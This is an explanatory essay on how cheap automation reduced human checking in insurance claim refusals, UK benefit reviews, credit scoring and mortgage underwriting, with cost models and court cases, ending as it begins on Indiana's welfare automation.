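# How cost savings lowered the checks on automated decision systems, and what that predicts for AI agents

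## The checks that automation replaced and the economics of dropping them

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or triggers them by default, with little or no human judgement on each case. Lenders use such systems to grant credit, welfare departments to stop or reclaim benefits, and police forces to decide where to patrol. Organisations adopt them mostly because people are expensive, but a good part of those people's work was checking, such as reading the file, ringing an employer or asking the claimant. Cutting staff costs therefore tends to cut checking too. An organisation's verification bar is the amount and quality of evidence it requires before it relies on a decision, or on the system behind it. The question is whether cheap automation has lowered that bar, and if so why. It has become pressing again because firms and governments now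 hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions, such as editing code or sending payments, with limited supervision.

Many American states expect a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the insurer Cigna handled such refusals in 2023. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that each refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills. Cigna then drew up a list, known internally as PXDX, that matched procedures to diagnoses. Software flagged the claims that did not match, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months of 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna calls this account biased and incomplete. It says that it built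 the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it is incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them.

In a 2014 presentation, Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that the company would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or around $135 a claim. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the refusals would not have been worth making if a doctor had read each file.

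### Validation, case checks and appeals

People use the word "check" for at least three activities, which cost different amounts and catch different mistakes.

Validation means testing a whole system against known outcomes, before or during use. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, describes how caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk requests and a control group, with the risk scores removed. DWP found the model about three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk. It also found that the model sent too many claimants over 45, and too many people who were not UK nationals, for review,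 a pattern that a caseworker looking at one file could not have noticed. Validation is a largely fixed cost, so it costs little per case in a big system, but it doesn't show which individual decisions are wrong. It also needs data, and DWP had enough to test for unfairness on only one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects.

A case check means looking at the evidence in one case before acting on it. Since 2022 DWP has run Targeted Case Review, in which rules select most of the Universal Credit claims for review and people carry out the reviews. The claimant has two weeks to send in evidence, and an agent reads it and interviews the claimant by telephone before anyone corrects the payment. Agents complete about one case a day. National Audit Office figures suggest that DWP spent around £358 million on 1.15 million reviews in three years, or roughly £310 each. Reviews can be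 much cheaper. When DWP paid councils to re-examine claims for Housing Benefit, which helps with rent, DWP's *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to council staff, priced a full review at £21.43 for 57 minutes' work, although councils in the pilot had reported an average of 24 minutes. The two prices do not cover the same things, and neither includes the claimant's time or the worry that a missed deadline can mean a suspended payment.

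An appeal is a review that the affected person starts after the decision has taken effect. This is often the cheapest arrangement for the organisation because it pays to review only the cases that somebody contests, but it also catches errors only in those cases. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so at least 95% of refusals would stand whether or not they were correct. One patient who appealed was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. An outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the disputed $350 blood test.

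The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to how often unappealed decisions are wrong. In a letter to Cigna, a member of Congress suggested that PXDX might be leaving patients with bills that Cigna should have paid. The member pointed to a different group of decisions, refusals to approve treatment in advance, about 80% of which were overturned on appeal, according to ProPublica. The suggestion may be right, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the two kinds of decision differ.

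### Hit rates and base rates

Suppose a rule flags claims that look wrong. A correct claim that it flags is a false positive, and the share of flagged claims that turn out to be wrong is the hit rate. The hit rate depends on the rule, but it depends just as much on the base rate, the share of wrong claims in the group to which someone applies the rule. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of wrong claims that the rule flags, and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake, then

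hit rate = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In a risky group of 10,000 claims, of which 20% are wrong, a rule with *r* = 90% and *f* = 10% flags 1,800 wrong claims and 800 correct ones, a hit rate of 69%. If only 2% of the 10,000 claims are wrong, the same rule flags 180 wrong claims and 980 correct ones. The hit rate drops to under 16%, although *r* and *f* have not changed.

Real base rates vary by more than that. DWP estimates in the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) put overpayments in 2025–26 at 0.2% of spending on the State Pension, 8.5% on Universal Credit and 10% on Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. These are shares of money, not of claims, but they suggest that a rule that worked tolerably on Universal Credit would do worse on the State Pension.

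The hit rate of Housing Benefit reviews seems to have fallen as DWP extended them to lower-risk cases. In a 2019 pilot with 16 councils, reviews changed the award in 64% of the cases that DWP's risk model rated high and 22% of those rated medium. Based on the pilot, DWP planned 400,000 reviews a year. Its *A9/2020* (2020) relaunched the scheme that October with a request for reviews of the 200,000 highest-risk cases. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a campaign group's statement based on DWP's own data, puts the hit rate after three years at about one in three and the money spent on fruitless reviews at £4.4 million. In the pilot, a mix of one high-risk case to three medium-risk cases would have produced roughly the same hit rate. But the caseload was also changing as claimants moved to Universal Credit, so the extension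 to lower-risk cases may not fully explain the fall.

Targeted Case Review shows a similar decline. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), agents found something wrong in 32% of 24,180 reviews in the first year, 24% of 202,130 in the second and 20% of 923,630 in the third. The third-year figure is lower than the 24% that DWP found in a random sample of claims. DWP says this is because the random sample counts any error over 10p, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. In its equality analysis, DWP also says that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. The two claims are hard to reconcile from the published figures, and it is not clear how much targeting adds.

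For claimants, the hit rate matters less than what happens after the flag. If the hit rate is 20% and someone checks each flagged case, four in five flagged claimants go through a tiresome review and keep their money. If the flag itself stops the payment or creates the debt, those same claimants receive a wrong decision and have to appeal it.

### Why an organisation drops a check worth keeping

A simple model covers most of the economics. Checking a case costs *c* and has probability *q* of preventing an error that would cause a total loss of *L*. The organisation bears a share *s* of that loss. Society gains from the check if *qL* > *c*, but the organisation gains only if *sqL* > *c*.

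If *q* = 0.2, *L* = $1,500 and *s* = 0.1, a check that costs *c* = $40 is worth 0.2 × $1,500 = $300 to society. It is worth only a tenth of that, $30, to the organisation, so a manager who looks only at the organisation's budget drops it. Across 1,000 cases, dropping the check saves the organisation a net $10,000 and costs other people $270,000. This $270,000 is the externalised error cost, the part of the loss that falls on someone other than the organisation using the system. With these numbers, the organisation would keep the check if it bore a little over 13% of the loss (*c*/*qL*), so a fairly modest duty to compensate people could change the decision.

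Automation enters the model through *c*. When a caseworker has to read the file to reach any decision, the check is part of deciding and hardly appears as a separate expense. Once software produces the decision for pennies, reading the file becomes an extra $40 that someone has to justify. Catalini, Hui and Wu have built a fuller model of verification cost with AI in mind, but the simple inequality is enough to classify most of the older cases.

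It also implies that some checks should be dropped. If the software is good enough to lower *q* from 0.2 to 0.02, the check costs $40 and prevents only $30 of loss, so society is better off without it. But an organisation needs validation to know *q*, and when it stops looking at individual cases, it also stops collecting the evidence that could show *q* was higher than it thought.

Sometimes *s* is effectively negative because the organisation profits from its own mistakes. When an insurer wrongly refuses a $350 claim and the patient pays, the insurer gains $350. Strictly, that money is a transfer, so *L* should count only the further harm, such as debt, missed treatment or months of letters. Benefit overpayments are nearly the reverse, since the state loses the money. During the pandemic DWP suspended some of its controls on Universal Credit to get payments out quickly. It later restored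 them and added more, with £6.7 billion earmarked over nine years for work on fraud and error. The National Audit Office reports that the overpayment rate fell from 12.4% in 2023–24 to 9.7% in 2024–25. DWP paid heavily for checks on errors that cost it money, as the model would predict, though one department's history does not prove the model.

Where reviewers are few, checking each case also limits how many cases an organisation can act on, and that limit can matter more than the cost of the check. DWP expects the reviews it had completed by March 2025 to save £1,168 million, or about £1,000 per review, and each review cost about £310. On those averages, every flagged claim that no agent reaches looks like a missed net saving of about £700, though the next claim down the list would presumably yield less. An organisation in that position could act on every flag at once if it dropped the check,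 which is a much stronger motive than saving £310 a case. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, gave ProPublica a similar reason, saying that manual review of every refusal would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

A shortage of staff does not necessarily rule out human checks, though. DWP started Targeted Case Review with seven agents and had 3,100 by April 2024. When it concluded that it could not recruit enough people, it hired a contractor, which supplied about 2,600 more. DWP's own officials still made the decisions about entitlement. The Treasury funded the expansion because it expected a return.

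### How the Supreme Court weighed the same costs

American judges make a related calculation when they decide how much checking the Constitution requires before a government takes something away. The US Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and get a supervisor's agreement. The recipient could then ask a more senior official to review the papers and could send in a written statement, but could have a hearing in person only after the payments had stopped. The Court held, with three justices dissenting, that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. Recipients had to be able to speak, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official had to give reasons for the outcome.

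The justices based this on the size of the loss. Someone wrongly cut off from welfare loses "the very means by which to live while he waits", and a person looking for the next meal is badly placed to fight an agency. The city argued that stopping payments at once protected public funds, and that holding hearings afterwards would mean fewer of them, because most people never contest a termination. This is the same reasoning as Cigna's 5%. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover payments made to ineligible people in the meantime, but it held that the recipient's interest clearly outweighed the expense. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, predicted that governments would respond by investigating applicants exhaustively before enrolling them, and that some needy people would never receive anything as a result. His point applies to the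 cost model too, because an organisation that has to keep one check may recover the expense somewhere else in a way that harms other people.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits, allowing the government to stop them without a prior hearing. A state agency had sent Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him that it had provisionally found him no longer disabled, and invited him to respond. He wanted a hearing before his benefits stopped. Justice Powell's majority opinion (1976) set out three factors that courts still use: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These factors correspond fairly closely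 to *L*, *q* and *c*.

Eldridge's claim was weaker than the one in *Goldberg* on each factor. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a wrongful cut-off would usually do less damage, and a claimant who eventually won received full back pay. The decision depended mainly on medical reports, and doctors can present their findings in writing better than a welfare recipient can argue a case in writing. Extra hearings would cost money that might in the end come from other claimants. Powell added that cost alone could not decide the outcome, and conceded that a claimant might wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

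The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Among reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed, 58.6% were reversed. The reversal rate was 12.2% across all terminations, or 3.3% excluding mistakes the agency corrected at reconsideration, an earlier and quicker stage. Powell treated these numbers as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could bring new evidence at each stage. Justice William Brennan, dissenting with Justice Thurgood Marshall, pointed out that while Eldridge waited, a lender foreclosed on the family's home, and he, his wife and their children ended up sleeping in one bed.

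Under the constitutional test, judges count the claimant's whole loss, while a manager counts only the share that falls on the agency's budget. In the model's terms, judges ask whether *qL* exceeds *c*. But the test applies only to governments, and judges give substantial weight to the good faith of officials. In both cases, a person had examined the file before payments stopped, and the dispute was over whether to add a hearing. Powell's confidence in the disability procedure rested on the questionnaire, the doctors' reports and the chance to reply, so his conclusion would not extend to an agency that had removed those steps through automation.

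### The human baseline

The older human procedures also produced errors. In a footnote to *Goldberg*, the majority mentioned the welfare bureaucracy's difficulties in reaching correct decisions. Many organisations never measured how often their staff were right. DWP's current series of fraud and error estimates goes back only to 2005–06, and it still assumes a rate for benefits it has never sampled, typically borrowed from a similar benefit. The National Audit Office reports that official error, meaning mistakes by the authorities themselves, led to an estimated £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025–26. Human rules can also be wrong for years and affect many people. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a parliamentary committee's report, describes how DWP's 2015 guidance on averaging earnings led it to wrongly record about 26,000 carers as overpaid over ten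 years. DWP now has to review 200,000 cases. Researchers comparing human judgement with statistical formulas have often found the formulas at least as accurate.

The claim that an automated system had weaker checks than the process it replaced needs evidence about both, and about what staff actually did rather than what the manual required. The Cigna case shows why. According to the company's own presentation, Cigna had paid every claim for the nerve test without review before PXDX, so the system did not replace a doctor's careful review of those claims. It may have done so for some other claims.

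## Credit scoring, from store cards to mortgages

In the 1950s, an American who wanted credit from a department store or a bank usually had to satisfy a credit manager. The historian Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that part of the manager's job was guessing whether the applicant was organised, mature and responsible. A manager could turn someone down for suspected alcoholism, or because of their race, sex or marital status.

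Many lenders also gave their staff fixed knock-out rules. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) calls them hurdles and gives a maximum debt-to-income ratio as an example. An officer could reject an applicant who failed one hurdle without looking at the others, so a long record of prompt repayment could not make up for slightly too much debt. Otherwise, officers relied on their own experience, and two officers at the same lender could easily disagree about the same applicant.

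### How a scorecard works

A scorecard replaces the hurdles with a total score. *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004) dates the first commercial scorecards to 1958, when Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built them for a finance company in St Louis. Their firm, Fair Isaac, built its scorecards from lenders' own past loans. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of these scorecards, describes how the firm collected samples from credit offices and hired housewives to process the data.

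Developers need plenty of loans that went bad, and a traditional rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500. They turn each borrower's record into characteristics, such as the share of a credit limit in use, and divide each characteristic into ranges. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then estimates how strongly each range goes with repayment, and the developers convert the estimates into points. They may start with hundreds of characteristics, but a typical scorecard keeps eight to fifteen, because many of the rest repeat the same information. A made-up scorecard with three might look like this:

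| Characteristic | Most points | Fewer points | Fewest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the last two years | None: 40 | One: 15 | Two or more: 0 |
| Share of credit limits in use | Under 50%: 30 | 50–90%: 15 | Over 90%: 0 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years: 30 | 2–10 years: 20 | Under 2 years: 5 |

If the lender sets the cut-off at 60, an applicant with one missed payment, low balances and a 12-year-old account scores 15 + 30 + 30 = 75 and gets the loan, although a rule against missed payments would have excluded them. An applicant with no missed payments who has nearly used up the limit on a new account scores 40 + 0 + 5 = 45 and is refused. Each score corresponds to odds of repayment. If eight borrowers repaid for every one who defaulted at 60 points, and every 20 points above that doubled the ratio, the odds would be 8 × 2^((score − 60)/20), or about 13.5 to 1 for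 the first applicant.

Before a lender relies on the scorecard, the developers test it on a hold-out sample of past loans that they kept back while choosing the points. In a sample of 2,000 loans, for example, 200 might have gone bad. If 120 of the bad loans and 360 of the 1,800 good ones score below 60, a cut-off of 60 would reject 60% of the bad loans and 20% of the good ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. The largest gap at any possible cut-off is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 for a useless score to 100 for a perfect one. Lending only at 60 and above would have cut the share of bad loans from 10% to about 5%.

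But only 120 of the 480 borrowers below the cut-off, or 25%, defaulted. The fair-lending consultant Calvin Bradford made this complaint about scoring in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a collection of statements by supporters and critics. Bradford thought that in prime lending, the market for borrowers with good credit, close to 90% of the people below a typical cut-off would have repaid. Peter McCorkell, Fair Isaac's general counsel, conceded in the same collection that scoring rejects many good borrowers, but said it should be compared with human judgement. McCorkell claimed that scoring consistently improved on human judgement by 20 to 30%, through either fewer delinquencies or more acceptances.

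That figure comes from a company that sells scorecards. In one Fair Isaac comparison, scoring would have beaten the loan officers on all eight loan portfolios in the study. Bradford pointed out that the data came from lenders already looking to replace their human systems, which may not have been the best examples of human judgment. Every lender's own testing also has a gap, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The hold-out sample therefore contains only people whom the previous system accepted.

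Developing a scorecard is expensive, but the Federal Reserve Board notes that a lender then pays little more to score a few million applications than a few hundred. By contrast, each application that a loan officer reviews adds to the officer's hours. In small-business lending, according to Fair Isaac, scoring reduced 8 to 12 hours of work to 30 minutes. The Board doubts that lenders could have offered huge numbers of small loans at the interest rates of 2007 without scoring. By the end of the 1970s, about 60% of the largest American banks and 70% of finance companies were using scores for at least one type of credit.

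### What the Federal Reserve found

Congress ordered the Board's study in 2003, amid concern that scoring might harm minorities. Little research existed on the question, because credit files do not record race and the law generally stops lenders from asking about it except for mortgages. The Board's staff therefore combined data from two sources. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, supplied the credit files of 301,536 anonymous people as they stood in June 2003 and December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied those people's race, sex, age and national origin.

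Staff could then count how many people with a given score in 2003 fell at least 90 days behind on a debt, or worse, over the next 18 months. They tested two commercial scores and built their own from 19 characteristics, chosen from 312 candidates, so that they could examine its components.

In every group that the Federal Reserve Board examined, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on repayments, and this held for all three scores. But average scores differed widely between groups. On a scale where 50 marks the middle of the population, the average was 54.8 for Asian Americans, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white Americans, 38.2 for Hispanic Americans and 25.6 for Black Americans. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood characteristics, including estimated income, removed more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three-quarters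 of the gap between Hispanic and white people. The Board had no data on individuals' wealth, employment or actual income, so it could not say what explained the rest.

A score might predict well only because some of its characteristics stand in for race. To test this, staff re-estimated their model on people of a single race, so that no characteristic could stand in for race, and scores barely changed. Scores did change when staff ran the same test for age, because the length of a credit history partly reflects age. Black borrowers fell behind more often than others with the same score. Recent immigrants fell behind less often, so their scores were somewhat too low, probably because their short credit histories look like those of young people.

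The evidence on access to credit is weaker. The share of families with debts rose between 1983 and 2004, and the Board concluded that scoring had probably contributed to the increase. But deregulation and other technology were also changing lending in those years, and scoring spread too early for a reliable before-and-after comparison. The Board found no compelling evidence that any one group gained markedly more than the others.

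### The soundness test in Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from refusing credit on grounds such as race, sex, marital status or religion. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), such a system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and its purpose must be to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. The developers must validate it by accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions get worse. A lender that buys a scorecard built on other lenders' customers must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them.

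Regulation B classes all other methods as judgemental and requires no comparable evidence for them. A credit manager did not need a sample of 1,500 bad loans to justify distrusting people who often changed jobs. The difference is partly practical. A scorecard always gives the same answer for the same data, so a statistician can test it, whereas the Board thought human methods were probably inconsistent even within one firm.

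BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that the regulation's definition of a sound scoring system serves only to determine how a system may use an applicant's age. A lender with a sound system may give points for age, provided that it does not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. A lender may also use an untested scorecard, but must then follow the stricter limits on age that apply to loan officers. Regulation B therefore gave lenders a reason to validate their scorecards but did not require it. Lenders that kept their loans had a stronger reason, because they would lose their own money on a bad scorecard. Bank examiners also reviewed scoring models for validity and fairness.

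Validation also helped lenders defend discrimination cases. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test", which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a consumer-law centre's critique, traces to 1977. A lender could break the law unintentionally if a practice harmed a protected group more than others and lacked a sufficient business justification, or if a less harmful method would have worked as well. Proof that a scorecard predicted default did much to establish that justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now issues the regulation, abolished the effects test from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm summary, lists no change to the definition of a sound scoring system. Lenders still have strong commercial reasons to test whether a score predicts default, but less legal reason to look for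 an equally accurate one that turns away fewer minority applicants.

### Wrong files, secret formulas and missing records

The cheaper system was therefore validated to a higher standard than the people it replaced. But the Board acknowledged that a loan officer who gives an application individual attention may notice mistakes in a credit file, while scoring offers no chance to do so. It also reported that studies of the files' accuracy had reached very different conclusions.

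McCorkell said that mortgage underwriters, who assess a loan's risk, could once disregard an item that the applicant disputed. With scoring, the number stays the same until someone gets the credit bureau to change the underlying record. Fair Isaac and the big mortgage buyers told lenders to ignore scores they knew were based on wrong data, but McCorkell admitted that many lenders did not make the effort to document such cases. The applicant then had to get the file corrected, which could take a long time. A hold-out test measures average accuracy with these errors already included, so it cannot show how many people are in that position.

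Secrecy affects applicants more than it affects the quality of the testing. A lender can compare scores with repayments without knowing the formula, and human judgement was hardly transparent either. Applicants, however, get at most four standard reasons why their score is not higher. Bradford had seen the file of a man whose score was low because he had too many open lines of credit. The man consolidated his debts, as credit counsellors often advise, and then got low scores for having too few lines, although he had never missed a payment.

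People without credit files have no score. A lender is supposed to assess them by hand, but McCorkell conceded that this may not always happen. Without that assessment, they may be worse off than under the old credit manager, who could have asked about their rent. The Board suggested adding rent and other regular bills to credit files.

### Scores move into mortgages

Most early scorecards were custom-made for one lender and one kind of loan. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced the FICO score, which uses only credit bureau records and which any lender can buy. It ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any account, usually within the next 18 to 24 months. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies chartered by Congress that buy mortgages from lenders, recommended it for home loans.

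Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at first used credit scores to decide how closely people should review each loan. Fannie Mae had found that borrowers scoring 620 or less were a very small share of all borrowers but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Both companies then built such thresholds into automated underwriting software, which makes a recommendation based on the score, the applicant's debts and income, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Bubb and Kaufman write in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* that the lender usually made the loan if the software returned "approve", and that if it returned "refer", an underwriter might look at cash reserves and unusual sources of income, ask about recent setbacks, and perhaps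 interview the applicant.

This was a sensible way to ration expensive checks, but it made lenders depend heavily on the score, whose validation did not quite match the new use. A mortgage can last 30 years, and research at Freddie Mac had found that the score's predictive power dropped by about a quarter when the study period lengthened from two years to between three and five. McCorkell, whose company sold the score, wrote that it was not designed specifically for mortgage risk and that some lenders relied on it too much.

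Lenders also began to collect less evidence when an applicant had a good score, because they treated the score as a reason to skip it. Fishelson-Holstine lists the savings as benefits of scoring: less verification, accepting a tax form instead of checking income, and "drive-by" appraisals instead of full ones. Loans with little or no proof of income had been rare, but Keys, Piskorski and colleagues describe them as commonplace by the boom of the 2000s. Among the subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) in one large database, their share rose from about 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2006.

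Over the same years, subprime lenders came to securitise most of their new loans, which means bundling them and selling investors the right to the repayments. The securitised share rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. A lender that sells a loan passes on most of the risk of default, so it loses much of its reason to check the borrower's details with their employer.

### Lending on either side of 620

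It is hard to show that selling loans made lenders careless, because the loans they sell may differ from the ones they keep. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) tried to address this by comparing borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620, who should have been nearly identical. They argued that a loan at 620 was easier to sell than one at 619 because private investors had adopted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's threshold as a rule of thumb.

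Their data covered more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had securitised. They fitted one smooth curve to the scores below 620 and another to the scores above it:

*Y* = α + β*T* + θ*f*(*S*) + δ*T f*(*S*) + ε.

*Y* is the number of loans at each credit score, *S* is the score minus 620, *f* is a flexible curve, ε is random error, and *T* is 1 for scores of 620 or above and 0 for lower scores. β is the jump in the number of loans at 620.

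The number of loans with little documentation roughly doubled at a score of 620. Loans just above that line defaulted more often than those just below it, although they should have been very slightly safer. Their default rate within two years was higher by 10 to 25% of the 5% average, or about half a percentage point to one point. Different loan terms do not explain this, because interest rates and down payments did not jump at the line. Fully documented loans had a similar jump in numbers at 600, but no significant difference in defaults. This fits the paper's explanation, because a lender that already has proof of income and assets has less to find out.

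Bubb and Kaufman accept that defaults jumped, but not that securitisation was the reason. If it was, the share of loans that lenders sold should also have risen at a credit score of 620. Data containing only sold loans could not show whether it did. They used records of both sold and retained loans, and found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 and 660, but the share sold did not.

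They think lenders were following Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's instructions to investigate more below the thresholds. Their model resembles the cost model for dropping checks. Let *x* be the chance that an applicant repays, *s* the chance that an investigation exposes someone who would default, and *c* its cost as a fraction of the loan. If a defaulter repays nothing, investigating is worthwhile when (1 − *x*)*s* > *c*, or *x* < 1 − *c*/*s*. With *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.02, the lender investigates anyone less than 96% likely to repay and approves everyone else without investigating. Defaults then jump just above the cut-off, even if the lender keeps every loan.

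Keys and co-authors replied that their critics had wrongly pooled two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other supplying private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003–2007 belonged to both kinds of owner at different times. They also found that the cut-offs persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data that included loans held by banks and again concluded that securitisation had affected screening of subprime loans with little documentation.

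The share of loans sold does not jump at the cut-off, which is a serious problem for the original argument. Loan sales cannot fully explain the mortgage crisis in any case, since lenders securitised about 65% of new mortgage lending by value in 1993 and 68% in 2006. Both sides agree that lenders checked applicants less above the cut-off and that more of those loans went bad, but they disagree about whether lenders were being careless with other people's money or saving on checks in a reasonable way.

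### Default models that stopped working

Investors had their own statistical models for estimating how many loans in a bundle would default. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that these models failed because lenders' behaviour had changed. For example, suppose 100 applicants have the same score and ten of them would default. A loan officer asks about their jobs and finds reasons to refuse five of the ten. The lender makes 95 loans and has five defaults, so a statistician records the risk at that score as just over 5%. If the officer stops asking, the lender makes 100 loans and has ten defaults. The default rate almost doubles, although nobody's score has changed. A relationship estimated under one set of incentives may not hold under another, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

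Rajan and his co-authors studied securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. They first measured how much of the variation in interest rates was explained by two facts that investors could see, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. These explained about 3% of the variation in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Lenders seem to have made less and less use of anything else they knew about the borrower.

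Next they fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold a smaller share, and applied it to loans from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments and little documentation, about whom an officer's questions would have revealed the most. As a check, they fitted the model to only the earliest loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, and the errors averaged roughly zero.

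About half of the model's error remained when Rajan and colleagues allowed for changes in house prices and kept updating the model with newer loans, so falling prices do not seem to explain all of it. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predictions of default on loans with no documentation by about 60%, but by then investors already owned the loans. An index tied to the top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. Investors and lenders took heavy losses, and many borrowers lost their homes. In 2010 Congress required firms that securitise mortgages, or the original lenders, to keep 5% of the risk, with exceptions.

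Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation by private firms was the main cause of such models' failures. They tested models on millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including many from after 2008, when private securitisation had almost vanished. Both logistic regressions and a machine-learning method could be very inaccurate when tested on loans from a different period than the loans used to build them. They attribute this to changes in the economy, which alter the link between a borrower's characteristics and later events that lead to default, such as a fall in house prices. Building the models on data from both good and bad years generally helped the regressions but did little for the machine-learning method.

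This does not rule out a role for lenders' incentives before 2008, and lenders kept selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac afterwards. Under either explanation, testing a model on held-out loans from the same years would not have exposed the risk, because those loans came from the same economy and the same lending habits. Regulation B's requirement that lenders periodically revalidate their models is a better safeguard, but it works slowly. If it takes two years to see which loans go bad, a lender can make two years' worth of bad loans before revalidation reveals the problem.

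### Valuing the house by software

Current American rules are stricter about testing models than about looking at individual homes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must put any credit score they require through a four-stage validation and approval process set out in the Code of Federal Regulations. Meanwhile, fewer loans need a full appraisal, the traditional check on what an individual house is worth. An automated valuation model can estimate the price almost instantly from property records and past sales.

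Kiefer and Mayock describe how mortgage lenders came to need fewer full appraisals. Federal regulators used to require one for mortgages above $250,000 and let lenders use a simpler evaluation, often from a model, for smaller loans. In October 2019 they raised the threshold to $400,000. An analysis of 2017 loans suggested that this would increase the share of covered transactions exempt from a full appraisal from 56% to 72%. The threshold does not apply to loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which introduced their own appraisal waivers in 2016 and 2017. If a loan meets certain conditions, they accept a value from an earlier appraisal or a model. Only about 3.7% of the loans submitted to Freddie Mac's software in January 2018 were eligible, but the conditions have since loosened. In early 2025 the two companies raised the maximum loan eligible for a waiver on a home purchase from 80%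 to 90% of the property's value.

In 2024 six federal agencies adopted quality-control standards for automated valuation models, which took effect in October 2025. Mortgage lenders and firms that securitise mortgages must have procedures to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with discrimination law. The agencies set no minimum accuracy and left each institution to design its own tests. A model could pass those tests and still misprice a house with a flooded basement, which an appraiser who went inside would probably notice.

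## Automated benefit decisions in Indiana and Michigan

A lender that relies on a bad scorecard usually loses some of its own money, but when a welfare agency wrongly refuses someone food stamps or accuses them of fraud, most of the loss falls on that person, and the agency may even gain. Indiana and Michigan automated such decisions in the decade after 2006. Indiana mainly wanted to cut administrative costs. Michigan wanted that too, but it also wanted to recover money from fraudsters, and it could fine anyone it found guilty four times the benefits in dispute.

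### Indiana's contract with IBM

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's administration of food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) "America's worst welfare system". However, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that Indiana's food stamp error rates in 2007 were lower than those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan, though slightly above the national average. State officials also worried that caseworkers who knew their clients personally might help them cheat. In one well-publicised case, a caseworker and members of an Indianapolis church had defrauded the state of $62,000.

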